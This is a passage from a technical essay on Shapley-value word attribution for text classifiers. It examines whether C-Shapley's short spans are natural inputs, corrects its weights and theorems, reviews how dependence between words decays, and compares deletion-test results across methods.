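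Janzing and colleagues have a good answer for people who want to know what function a model computes. For that purpose, "It not heartwarming" is a legitimate query, and the only benefit of C-Shapley's restriction is that it saves computation. But people who want to know how a classifier treats real reviews have reason to prefer inputs that resemble those reviews, so they need to know whether short spans do.

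### How little of the text a span contains

The longest spans in Chen and colleagues' experiments were four words, which is about 1.2% of an average 326-word movie review, 4% of an average text in the Yahoo! Answers data and 9% of an average news item. The experiments replaced missing words with blank tokens, so a typical query about a movie review consisted of at most four words and more than 320 blanks.

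A text with gaps can be much closer to the original than a short span is. If four random words are missing from a 326-word review, almost 99% of it remains, and most people could read it without difficulty. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even minor substitutions can push a text out of distribution and destabilize predictions, whereas images usually tolerate local noise. Still, a review with four missing words is probably a more natural input than four words alone.

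The exact Shapley value weights all text lengths equally, but C-Shapley gives far more weight to very short texts. The table shows this for a word in the middle of a 326-word review, with no limit on span length. For each comparison, it uses the length of the text that includes the target word.

| Length of the text | Share of weight in the exact Shapley value | Share of weight in C-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
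| Up to 4 words | 1% | 67% |
| 5 to 163 words | 49% | 32% |
| More than 163 words | 50% | 1% |

In practice the imbalance is greater, because computation requires a limit on span length. This limit excludes long spans, which are probably the most natural partial texts. For example, the first half of a review still reads like a review.

The exact calculation's texts are still not natural. Keeping a random half of the words in a 326-word review leaves about 82 separate pieces averaging two words each, which are hard to read. KernelSHAP favors texts that keep nearly all of the words or very few. If it draws coalitions in proportion to their total regression weight, about a third of its texts are missing at most 32 words, another third keep at most 32, and the rest fall in between.

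*LIPEx* (2023) restricted LIME to perturbed texts close to the original. The features LIME selected changed quickly as this limit tightened, so its usual explanations depended a good deal on heavily reduced texts far from the original.

Not all spans are good phrases either. Of the 30 spans of up to four words in "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks.", six cross the boundary between the two sentences.

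There is a better argument for spans with the movie review classifier that Chen and colleagues trained. This model moves a three-word window along the text and keeps only the strongest response from each of its 250 pattern detectors, so it depends more on short phrases than on the overall shape of the review. A four-word span surrounded by blanks produces six windows that contain a real word, and two of these are complete three-word sequences from the original review. Four isolated words produce twelve such windows, each with one word and two blanks.

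This reasoning suggests that spans are the more natural input for that classifier. It does not apply to the Yahoo! Answers classifier, an LSTM that processes words one after another and carries information along the whole sequence.

### Models trained on phrases

A short span would be less unusual if the training data already contained short phrases, as it does in SST-2. The data set's creators had people label phrases within sentences as well as whole sentences. Consistent with this, Hase and colleagues report that the training examples average 11.3 words, while the validation examples, which are complete sentences, average 23.2.

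The phrases in SST-2 are grammatical units, but many word spans are not. "Heartwarming or entertaining" would qualify, while "not heartwarming or" would not. A 23-word sentence has 253 spans of two or more words. Its parse tree, which repeatedly joins two neighboring units into a larger one, contains only 22 of them. SST-2 also leaves out phrases that people judged neutral, so even a classifier trained on it would have had fewer than 9% of these spans as separate training examples.

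It is also unclear how much this training helps. In some of the SST-2 tests, the choice of removal method still changed accuracy by more than 10 points, so training on phrases evidently did not make the models insensitive to how words are removed. A proper test would be to train one classifier on phrases and another only on complete sentences, then compare how they classify spans. No such experiment seems to have been published, and Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers on complete reviews, news items and answers.

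### Confident predictions from leftover words

Short texts do more harm when models respond to them with too little uncertainty. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that this often happens. They repeatedly removed the words that mattered least to a prediction and stopped before the prediction changed. They tested SNLI, questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and questions about an image (VQA).

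The model correctly answered one question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", with 78% confidence. After the procedure had reduced the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence. On average, the procedure left 2.3 words in the SQuAD questions, 1.5 in the SNLI sentences and 2.3 in the VQA questions. The models' confidence was about as high as before.

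People could not do the same. Their score on the SQuAD questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. Feng and colleagues also showed people a reduced text beside a version with words removed at random, and people preferred each about half the time.

These results somewhat overstate the problem for attribution methods. The procedure searched for leftover words that preserved the prediction, so the fragments it found do this unusually well. It also shortened only one part of the input. The model that received only "did" as the question still had the whole paragraph about Tesla, and might have picked the paragraph's most likely answer whatever the question was.

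The results are still a problem for C-Shapley, because the single words left over in these experiments, such as "did", "dancing" and "flower", are spans without gaps. For a word with neighbors on both sides, C-Shapley gives the comparison between that word alone and an empty text a weight of one third, whereas the exact Shapley value for a 326-word review gives it 1/326. By using only spans, C-Shapley thus gives more influence to the kind of input on which Feng and colleagues found misplaced confidence.

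They also lessened the problem by training the models further to spread their probability over all answers when given a reduced text. The procedure then had to keep more words (5.0 for SQuAD, 2.2 for SNLI and 2.9 for VQA), while accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed. Hase and colleagues' method instead trains a model to predict the original label from whatever words remain.

### How newer models handle damaged text

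Current language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including many fragments and errors, so they may handle damaged text better than earlier models. They often give the right answer when a text is damaged, but they may still process it differently from an ordinary one.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on benchmark questions with whole classes of words removed or the words shuffled. Two of the benchmarks, MNLI and ANLI, pose the same kind of question as SNLI. ANLI is harder because its creators asked people to write examples that would fool strong models. When nouns were removed, the seven models that answer without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. When words were shuffled, the four models with public weights kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and at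 most 27% on ANLI. Models kept most of their performance on SST-2, which suggests that methods that remove words face less of a problem on sentiment tasks.

The difference between MNLI and ANLI seems to come from giveaway words. In MNLI, a "not" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, and it remains when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this with 368 new questions that could not have been in the models' training data. All eight models handled missing nouns better when the questions had MNLI's style than when they lacked its cues. On a set of biomedical yes/no questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence passage, probably because they had already learned many of the answers.

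Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how natural a text is for a model. This problem also applies to Hase and colleagues' experiment, but it affects their comparison of removal methods less because the same words were missing each time.

Damaged texts also pushed some models toward a default answer, which is closer to the original concern. With nouns removed from the text, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% to 99% of the questions on three benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 87% of the MNLI questions, compared with 52% when the text was intact. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference, the share of above-chance performance that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept rose from 22% to 49%. The model had therefore extracted more information from the damaged text than its uncorrected answers showed.

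A default answer distorts attributions only in some comparisons. Suppose damaging a text shifts the log odds of "negative" by a fixed amount. If the text is damaged both with and without "not", the shift cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other. If removing "not" is what damages the text, the program attributes the whole shift to "not". Most comparisons in both the exact Shapley value and C-Shapley involve two damaged texts, so a fixed shift would have a limited effect on the attributions. A shift that varies with the length of the text or the number of gaps would not cancel.

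Models tolerate even more missing text in programming tasks. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gradually deleted words from the descriptions of 50 problems from the website LeetCode. They report that models still solved about 85% of the problems after losing 90% of the description. However, they also describe each of the ten steps as deleting a tenth of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% of the text, so they may have deleted less than reported. Hiding the descriptive function name lowered the share of problems solved to 65%. The models probably recognized well-known problems from a few clues. When the researchers changed a crucial word, for example from "max" to "min", only 54% of the answers changed accordingly.

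Other work suggests that models recover the gist of broken text better than its structure. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models often explained a scrambled expression correctly but failed to restore its order. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) found that models can pick out keywords from garbled text and infer how they relate, but that this depends on context, such as a natural question after the garbled part. A model might therefore interpret "It not heartwarming" sensibly in one prompt but not in another.

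*The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) found that moderately fragmented text caused more errors than extremely fragmented text. That study broke text inside words, so the parallel with missing words is loose, but the result is a reason not to assume that a text with fewer gaps is always easier for a model.

### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to compare spans with texts of the same length that have gaps, or to measure how probable the texts in a Shapley calculation are. A language model could estimate the probability of each text, which would at least show whether "not heartwarming or" is more typical of English than "It not heartwarming".

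Comparing the probabilities a language model gives to short spans and to sentences with gaps would not show which a classifier handles better. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that models usually give ill-formed sentences lower probabilities, but also give low probabilities to phrases that are merely odd in meaning, such as "drinkable cold laptops". *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced words in logic problems with nonsense words. This raised the texts' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts them, from about 10 to about 30, but perplexity did not reliably predict whether a model would solve a problem.

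A more relevant test follows from Hase and colleagues' argument. If the answers to odd texts depend on the random seed, copies of a classifier trained from different seeds should disagree more about odd texts than about ordinary ones. One could train ten copies and compare how much they disagree on each kind of text. The statistical test that Madsen and colleagues used would provide a second measure.

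An experiment to test whether short spans are more natural inputs than sentences with gaps would have to separate the effect of gaps from the effect of length. Comparing C-Shapley with the exact Shapley value wouldn't do this, because C-Shapley's texts are shorter and also have no gaps. L-Shapley is a better control because its texts come from the same few words around the target but can have gaps. Researchers could compare texts of the same length from the two methods to measure the effect of the gaps.

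## When does the connected score match the Shapley value?

Leaving out coalitions changes the scores as well as the inputs. Chen and colleagues prove two theorems that bound how far L-Shapley and C-Shapley can be from the exact Shapley value. Roughly, a word's score stays accurate if the word is nearly independent of the words the method ignores. The theorem for C-Shapley holds with the corrected weights but not with the printed ones.

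### The two theorems

In the theorems, the words of a text are random variables X₁ to X_d, and the model's output is a random variable Y. The value v(S) is based on the true conditional probability of Y given the words in S. Computing that probability would require averaging the model's output over complete, real texts that have those words in those positions.

Dependence between words is usually measured by mutual information, which compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

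I(A; B) = the average of log [P(A, B) / (P(A) P(B))]

Some pairs of values are rarer than independence predicts. Their logarithms are negative and cancel part of the average. Chen and colleagues prevent this by taking absolute values first, and call the result absolute mutual information:

Iₐ(A; B) = the average of |log [P(A, B) / (P(A) P(B))]|

Both measures are zero exactly when A and B are independent, but when the dependence is weak, the absolute version is much larger. If two fair coins agree 51% of the time, their mutual information is 0.0002 and their absolute mutual information is 0.02 (with natural logarithms, as throughout).

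The theorem for L-Shapley concerns a target word i and its neighborhood of order k. Let U be any set of other words in the neighborhood, possibly empty, and V any set of words outside it. Suppose that for every such U and V

Iₐ(Xᵢ; X_V | X_U) ≤ ε and Iₐ(Xᵢ; X_V | X_U, Y) ≤ ε

where the bar means "given". Then the error of L-Shapley, averaged over texts, is at most 4ε. (The theorem also allows the conditions to hold for a smaller set of words inside the neighborhood. If they hold for the neighborhood itself, the proof gives 2ε.)

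The C-Shapley theorem also assumes the same two limits for every span that contains the target, where U is the rest of the span and V is any set of words neither in the span nor next to it. The average error is then at most 6ε.

Two small examples show why both limits are needed, the one without the output and the one with it. Suppose two fair bits, far apart in the text, always have the same value, and the output is that value. Either bit alone predicts the output, so the Shapley value splits the credit of ln 2 (about 0.69) equally, giving each bit about 0.35. L-Shapley never includes both bits in the same query, so it gives each the full 0.69. The limit without the output rules this case out because the bits are dependent.

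Now suppose the bits are independent and the output is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Neither bit helps by itself, so L-Shapley scores both zero, but their Shapley values are again 0.35 each. The second limit, which conditions on the output, rules this case out because one bit determines the other once the output is known. This limit excludes distant words that interact with the target, while the first excludes distant words that duplicate the target's information.

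### How the proof works

The proof groups all coalitions by U, the connected span around the target, as in the derivation of the weights. If U has the total Shapley weight of its group, the error comes only from replacing the target's contribution to each full coalition with its contribution to U.

Let V be the other words in the coalition, and W the words of U without the target. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two contributions is

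log [P(Xᵢ, X_V | X_W, Y) / (P(Xᵢ | X_W, Y) P(X_V | X_W, Y))] − log [P(Xᵢ, X_V | X_W) / (P(Xᵢ | X_W) P(X_V | X_W))]

The average absolute value of the first logarithm is the absolute mutual information given W and the output, and the average absolute value of the second is the absolute mutual information given W alone. Each is at most ε, so replacing a full coalition with its span changes the contribution by at most 2ε on average. The error of the whole score is a weighted average of these changes, so it is also at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, ignoring everything outside the neighborhood adds at most 4ε of error, for a total of at most 6ε.

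### A counterexample with independent bits

The last steps work only if the weights of the spans add up to 1, and the printed weights do not. Suppose a text consists of independent fair bits and the output reveals all of them. Each known bit raises the log probability of the correct output by 0.69, whichever other bits are known, so every Shapley value is 0.69. The bits remain independent given the output, because the output determines them all, so ε is zero and the theorem implies that C-Shapley matches the Shapley value exactly.

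With the printed weights at k = 1, a bit in the middle of the text gets a score of 0.37, which is 8/15 of its Shapley value. The first and last bits get 0.29, or 5/12 of theirs. With the corrected weights, every bit gets its full Shapley value of 0.69, and the theorem's proof also holds.

If the printed weights shrank all scores equally, the ranking of the words would survive. But they shrink words near the ends of the text more, and the difference grows with k:

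| Order k | Share for a middle word | Share for the first or last word | End share relative to middle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/15 | 5/12 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 9/14 | 9/20 | 0.70 |
| Very large, in a long text | close to 1 | close to 1/2 | about 0.50 |

This can reverse a ranking even when ε is zero. Suppose we replace a middle bit with a symbol that has four equally likely values, and the last bit with one that has five. Their Shapley values are 1.39 and 1.61, but at k = 1 the printed weights give them 0.74 and 0.67, which ranks the middle symbol higher. In the movie review fragment, "sucks" would lose the most in this way because it comes last.

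### The guarantee is for a different score

The theorems apply to true conditional probabilities, but the experiments replace missing words with blank tokens, and the proof cannot cover this padding. Bayes' rule relates the model's outputs for different coalitions only if they all come from one joint distribution of texts and outputs. With padding, each output is whatever the model returns for that input. A model could return anything for padded texts without changing ε, which depends only on complete texts and their outputs.

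The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the problem that motivated C-Shapley. With true conditional probabilities, the model runs only on complete reviews that contain the selected words, so there are no strange fragments like "It not heartwarming" to avoid.

Part of the argument carries over to padding. Suppose that cutting any coalition down to the span around the target, within the neighborhood, changes the target's contribution by at most δ. Then the score with corrected weights is within δ of the exact Shapley value, by the same grouping of coalitions. But δ is a property of the model rather than of the language, and measuring it would require running the model on the texts with gaps that C-Shapley is designed to avoid.

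A smaller mismatch is that the theorems average the score over all classes, weighted by the model's probabilities, while the experiments score only the predicted class. With C classes, the predicted class has probability at least 1/C, so scoring it alone increases the bound by at most a factor of C. For true conditional probabilities, the bound becomes 12ε for movie reviews, with two classes, and 60ε for Yahoo! Answers, with ten.

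### How small ε would have to be

In a two-class problem, the theorems' version of v gives a text a total score of at most 0.69 on average, because that is the most information a text can give, on average, about which of two classes is correct. In a 326-word review, the average score per word is therefore at most about 0.002. For 6ε to be smaller than this, ε would have to be below 0.0004. Even two coins that agree 51% of the time have an ε about fifty times larger than that.

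For L-Shapley, a larger neighborhood can reduce ε because it leaves fewer words outside. For C-Shapley, ε has a lower limit that k does not affect. One of the spans in its theorem is the target word alone, and V can then be all the words at least two positions away. So ε is at least the absolute mutual information between the target and all of those words together.

Chen and colleagues describe the required structure as Markovian. In a Markov chain, each word depends directly only on the one before it, so distant words are irrelevant once the words in between are known. The theorems also require the target to be nearly independent of distant words when the words in between are missing, so even a perfect Markov chain generally has an ε above zero.

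The task also makes words depend on each other regardless of distance. A reviewer who hated a film uses negative words throughout, so "terrible" in the first line makes "sucks" in the last line more likely. By the chain rule for mutual information, ε is at least the target word's average contribution alone minus its average contribution when distant words are already present. In a long review, the other 300 words usually determine the label, so one more negative word adds almost nothing. Then ε is nearly as large as the word's contribution alone, and a bound of 4ε or 6ε is of little use.

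### How fast dependence fades in real text

Both methods rely on the intuition that distant words matter less. If dependence falls exponentially, each additional word of distance reduces it by the same factor, so a small neighborhood captures nearly all of it. If it follows a power law, the distance must double to reduce it by a constant factor, so a long tail of dependence on distant words remains.

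Lin and Tegmark (2016) proved in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that Markov chains never produce a power law, and found that mutual information between characters in English and French text roughly follows one. An earlier paper, *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, fitted a power law plus a constant to *Moby Dick* and Grimm's *Tales* for distances of 25 to 1,000 letters.

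*Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputed the result, arguing that Lin and Tegmark had not used standard natural language text. It reported an exponential decline up to 10 characters in one of the collections they had examined. Lin and Tegmark note that much of the long-range information in their data seems to come from poems in the French sample and HTML-like markup in the Wikipedia sample.

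Later work suggests that mutual information declines exponentially with distance at first, then more slowly. Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, found an exponential decline over distances of up to about ten characters in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. From 50 to 1,000 characters, the decline followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, so doubling the distance lowered the mutual information by about 19%. However, this power law did not appear in the part of the collection set aside for validation.

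*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used enough data to measure very weak dependence between characters. In C4, a large collection of web pages, strong dependence faded within 5 to 10 characters, but weak dependence persisted over thousands. This weak dependence fell by only about 8% each time the distance doubled (an exponent of about 0.12). The dependence was weaker in Wikipedia, and there were signs that it fell more steeply beyond about 1,000 characters.

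Five to ten characters is only one or two words, so most of the dependence between pairs of characters lies within even a small neighborhood, which favors L-Shapley and C-Shapley. But the theorems also assume a limit on how much all the distant words reveal together, and many weak clues can add up. In *L²M*, Zhuo Chen (not Jianbo Chen), Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used probabilities from large language models to estimate the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text, and found that it kept growing as a power of the length over thousands of tokens. They also constructed two families of distributions with the same decline in dependence between pairs but very different growth between blocks, so pairwise measurements cannot determine how much distant words reveal together.

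The theorems' condition is closer to the information that distant words provide about a word when the nearer ones are already known. *Morpheme Ordering Across Languages Reflects Optimization for Processing Efficiency* defines this for each distance t as the mutual information between two elements t positions apart, given everything between them. Adding up the values for all distances beyond T gives the amount by which learning all the earlier words would reduce uncertainty about the next word for a reader who already knew the last T words.

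In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how this uncertainty falls as the context grows. They trained language models from scratch on WikiText and on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The uncertainty followed a power law with an exponent of 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. If these power laws hold, a window must become about 8 times as long for TinyStories and 14 times as long for WikiText to halve the information outside it. Going from k = 2 to k = 4 would leave most of that information outside. Their data covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, but Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions kept improving out to about 10,000 characters for web pages and Wikipedia.

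These figures use only the words before the target. An explanation can also use the words after it, so distant words should add less. But the theorems also cover cases where few or no nearby words are known, and distant words reveal more in those cases. None of the measurements accounts for a classifier's output or uses absolute mutual information, and nobody seems to have estimated ε for a real classifier. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that ε is near 0.0004 for ordinary reviews.

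The actual error can be far below the bound of 6ε, because errors in opposite directions may cancel and the theorem assumes the worst case for every coalition. To find out how large the errors are, one has to compare the connected scores with the Shapley values directly.

### A direct comparison on short texts

Chen and colleagues made such a comparison on Yahoo! Answers texts of 9 to 12 words, which are short enough to run the model on every subset of words (512 to 4,096 runs per text). They compared each method's ranking of the words with the exact ranking, using Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations. Kendall's is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the words' positions in the two rankings. Both are 1 for identical rankings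 and −1 for reversed ones.

L-Shapley agreed best with the exact ranking and C-Shapley came second, but their advantage over the sampling methods was slight. Agreement rose with k. L-Shapley must eventually match the exact ranking perfectly, because it computes the exact Shapley value once the neighborhood covers the whole text. C-Shapley approaches the Myerson value instead, so some disagreement can remain at any k.

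The texts in this test were about a tenth as long as the average Yahoo! Answers text, which has 108 words. In a nine-word text, a neighborhood of order 4 around the middle word covers the entire text. The methods had few distant words to ignore, so the test is weak evidence of their accuracy on the longer texts they were designed for.

Exact Shapley values are impossible to calculate for a long review, but a very large sample could approximate them. About a thousand draws per feature worked for Štrumbelj and Kononenko. For a 326-word review, that would take about 327,000 model runs if the program adds the words of each random order one at a time and reuses each output. Chen and colleagues could make nearly a thousand runs in under a second in their main experiments, so this would have taken around five minutes per review.

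Using the exact ranking as the standard is also a problem because it depends on the model's outputs for texts such as "It not heartwarming". If those outputs are partly arbitrary, a method that avoids them should disagree somewhat with the exact Shapley value, and L-Shapley's lead over C-Shapley may partly reflect its use of the same odd texts. Rank correlation with the exact value measures how good the approximation is, so it can't show which method gives the better explanation.

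### Bias or variance

Permutation sampling is right on average, but any single run can be far off because the score depends on which orders the program draws. This kind of error is called variance. C-Shapley always returns the same score for the same text and model, but the coalitions it leaves out can make that score consistently too high or too low, which is called bias. A method's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance.

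Chen and colleagues tested how much the scores from sampling methods vary between runs. Their main experiments used four model evaluations per word. This gives permutation sampling only two draws per word if it evaluates the model twice for each draw, or about four if it reuses outputs within each ordering of the words.

The three-word text "is not good" from earlier gives a sense of the sizes involved. The exact Shapley value of "not" is 1.43, but half of all random orders give a contribution of only 0.2, and the rest give 2 or 3. The average of four draws has a standard deviation of 0.64. About one time in sixteen, all four draws are 0.2, and "not" looks almost irrelevant. The Myerson value of 1.10 is off by 0.33 every time. Sampling needs about 15 draws to bring its typical error down to that level, and beyond that it is more accurate. (Nobody would sample a three-word text, which has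 only eight subsets. The trade-off is the same for long ones, but the break-even point will differ.)

Chen and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches by using L-Shapley with a large neighborhood and sampling random orders of the words inside it. The neighborhood can then grow without an exponential increase in model runs. The larger neighborhood reduces the bias, but sampling adds some variance.

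With only a few model runs per word, a small bias may well be preferable to a large variance. The case for C-Shapley weakens when more runs are possible, because more draws bring a sampled score closer to the exact Shapley value, while a larger k eventually brings C-Shapley only to the Myerson value. With the printed weights, C-Shapley doesn't reach the Myerson value either.

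## Do the highest-scored words matter most to the model?

Researchers can rarely calculate exact Shapley values for long texts, so they usually judge attributions with a deletion test. They remove the words with the highest scores and run the model on the rest. If the prediction depended on those words, the model's confidence in it should fall sharply. The test is meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model relies on. An explanation could do well on this test without its scores coming close to the Shapley values.

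### Two ways to score the test

Hanjie Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, use two common scores. (C-Shapley was proposed by a different researcher, Jianbo Chen.) Let p be the probability the model assigns to its predicted class for the full text, and p′ the probability it assigns to the same class after the highest-scored words are removed.

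- AOPC = the average over texts of p − p′, with the top words deleted
- log-odds = the average over texts of log (p′ / p), with the top words padded

Higher AOPC and lower log-odds scores are better. Both names are a little misleading. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", but Hanjie Chen and colleagues measure it at one point on that curve, a fixed share of removed words. The log-odds formula uses probabilities rather than odds.

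In an invented example, a model gives the text "not heartwarming" an 80% probability of being negative. It gives "heartwarming" alone 10% and "not" alone 50%. If a method ranks "not" first, removing that word lowers the probability from 80% to 10%, for an AOPC of 0.70 and a log-odds score of −2.08. If a method ranks "heartwarming" first, removing it lowers the probability only to 50%, for scores of 0.30 and −0.47.

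AOPC and log-odds weight texts differently. A fall in the model's confidence from 99% to 50% and a fall from 50% to 1% both score 0.49 on AOPC, but their log-odds scores are −0.68 and −3.91. A few texts on which confidence falls close to zero can therefore dominate the log-odds average.

Sarpong and Commey list several other measures of faithfulness and note that they are not equivalent. "Sufficiency" reverses the deletion test by keeping only the top words and measuring how much confidence the model loses. Another measure checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one. Shapley values always do, but scores computed with C-Shapley's printed weights can be far off. A deletion test can miss this error because it uses only how the words rank.

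### The founding experiments

Jianbo Chen and colleagues ran deletion tests on three classifiers, using 1,000 test texts for each. Two were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect short patterns in a text, and the third was an LSTM. The researchers replaced a growing share of the highest-scored words with blank tokens and plotted the average log-odds score.

| Data set | Task | Model | Accuracy | Result |
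|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative movie reviews | CNN that reads words | 90.1% | L-Shapley first; LIME, KernelSHAP and C-Shapley slightly behind |
| AG News | Four news topics | CNN that reads characters | 90.1% | L-Shapley and C-Shapley ahead of the others |
| Yahoo! Answers | Ten question topics | LSTM | 70.8% | C-Shapley far ahead; LIME second |

Every method used the same number of model runs and the same blank tokens, so the comparison was fair in those respects. But the tests used the regression version of C-Shapley, which the theorems do not cover.

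The experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether gaps matter, because they in effect compared two ways of using spans. With four runs per word, L-Shapley could only use k = 1. At that order, every coalition that contains the target word is a span, and L-Shapley's weights are the corrected C-Shapley weights. L-Shapley, which came first on IMDB, was therefore identical to C-Shapley of order 1 with the correct weights.

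They suggest that L-Shapley and the sampling methods did poorly on Yahoo! Answers because the LSTM picks up relatively long phrases. This is plausible, since the regression used spans of four words while L-Shapley stopped at three. But the regression and L-Shapley also combine the model's outputs differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The small number of runs also put the sampling methods at a particular disadvantage.

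### A second comparison

Hanjie Chen and colleagues tested both methods against their own, HEDGE, which repeatedly splits a text where the interaction between neighboring parts is weakest. They explained the predictions of an LSTM, a CNN and BERT on 2,000 IMDB reviews and on single sentences from the SST collection of movie reviews. They also included leave-one-out, which scores a word by how much the model's confidence drops when only that word is missing.

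The first table gives AOPC after deleting the top 20% of words (higher is better).

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
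| L-Shapley | 0.431 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.637 | 0.623 | 0.347 |
| C-Shapley | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.331 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |

The second gives log-odds after padding the top 20% (lower is better).

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | −0.466 | −0.567 | −0.862 | −1.873 | −1.144 | −1.126 |
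| Permutation sampling | −0.454 | −0.550 | −0.836 | −1.597 | −1.108 | −1.037 |
| LIME | −0.449 | −0.542 | −0.186 | −1.810 | −1.091 | −0.133 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.443 | −0.448 | −0.723 | −1.409 | −0.806 | −0.849 |
| L-Shapley | −0.436 | −0.459 | −0.809 | −1.463 | −0.950 | −1.024 |
| C-Shapley | −0.425 | −0.446 | −0.754 | −1.427 | −0.928 | −0.973 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.361 | −0.423 | −0.765 | −1.261 | −0.727 | −0.917 |

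L-Shapley beat C-Shapley in all 12 comparisons, usually by a small margin. These comparisons come from only six pairs of model and data set, so they are not all independent. C-Shapley's large lead on the Yahoo! Answers LSTM did not recur on either LSTM here.

The cause of the gap is unclear because Hanjie Chen and colleagues don't specify the order k or the version of C-Shapley they used. If they used k = 1 for both methods, the coalitions are the same, so the gap must come from the weights or the regression. If they implemented the printed formula, its errors near the ends of a text would have hurt C-Shapley most on short sentences.

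Permutation sampling beat both methods in all 12 comparisons. It used 100 samples, and Hanjie Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes 200 times as much computation as HEDGE. With that many model runs, the trade-off between bias and variance favors sampling.

C-Shapley beat KernelSHAP in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Against leave-one-out, it lost five of six comparisons on AOPC, one of them by only 0.001, but won four of six on log-odds.

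HEDGE came first every time, which counts against the argument behind C-Shapley. To rank single words, HEDGE runs the model on each word alone, with padding in place of all the others. A word like "not" would score near zero under this rule, a mistake C-Shapley was designed largely to avoid. The mistake does little harm here, probably because most of a sentiment classifier's confidence comes from words like "sucks", which are negative on their own. The top 20% of an average IMDB review is about 65 words, which can include many words of this kind. Handling "not" correctly therefore does little to improve a method's average result on a deletion test over thousands of reviews.

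### How the removal method affects the winner

C-Shapley's mixed results against leave-one-out may reflect how the two tests remove words. Leave-one-out usually deletes a word to score it, while Shapley methods usually replace the missing words with padding. Hanjie Chen and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out did well because its way of choosing keywords matches the test.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this a general objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. A deletion test measures how important words are by removing them and observing how the output changes, so it is itself an attribution method. If it deletes a single word, it is leave-one-out. They therefore argue that the test measures how similar two attribution methods are, and they advise against using it to compare methods.

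One experiment demonstrates the problem by comparing leave-one-out, HEDGE and Marg on a BERT model trained on SST-2. Marg scores a word by averaging over the words that could plausibly replace it. The table gives each method's AOPC, where higher is better.

| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced | Unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
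| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method outperforms the others on the test that most resembles its own procedure. The first two columns are the better evidence because they differ only in how the test removes words. The third test also removes different words, so it measures something closer to sufficiency.

The results also conflict with the earlier comparison by Hanjie Chen and colleagues, in which HEDGE beat leave-one-out by 0.479 to 0.464 on SST with BERT when the test deleted words. Ju and colleagues also deleted 20% of the words, but HEDGE came last of the three methods. They used a different, less accurate BERT (86.4% against 92.4%), so a ranking of methods may not hold even between two versions of the same kind of model.

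The same problem arises outside text. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed depending on what replaced the missing parts of the input.

I think the advice of Ju and colleagues goes too far when the differences are large. On IMDB with BERT, LIME's AOPC was 0.060, and the next-lowest score was 0.223. LIME was also last when the test padded the words. A gap that remains when the removal method changes probably reflects a real failure. The gap between L-Shapley and C-Shapley also remains, but it is often only about 0.01 in AOPC, and a different copy of the model might reverse it.

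### Why exact Shapley values can lose

Even exact Shapley values would not always give the best result in a deletion test. Suppose a review contains "awful", "terrible" and "dull". Either "awful" or "terrible" raises the model's score for "negative" by 1.0, and having both adds nothing more. "Dull" always adds 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.5 each for "awful" and "terrible", and 0.4 for "dull".

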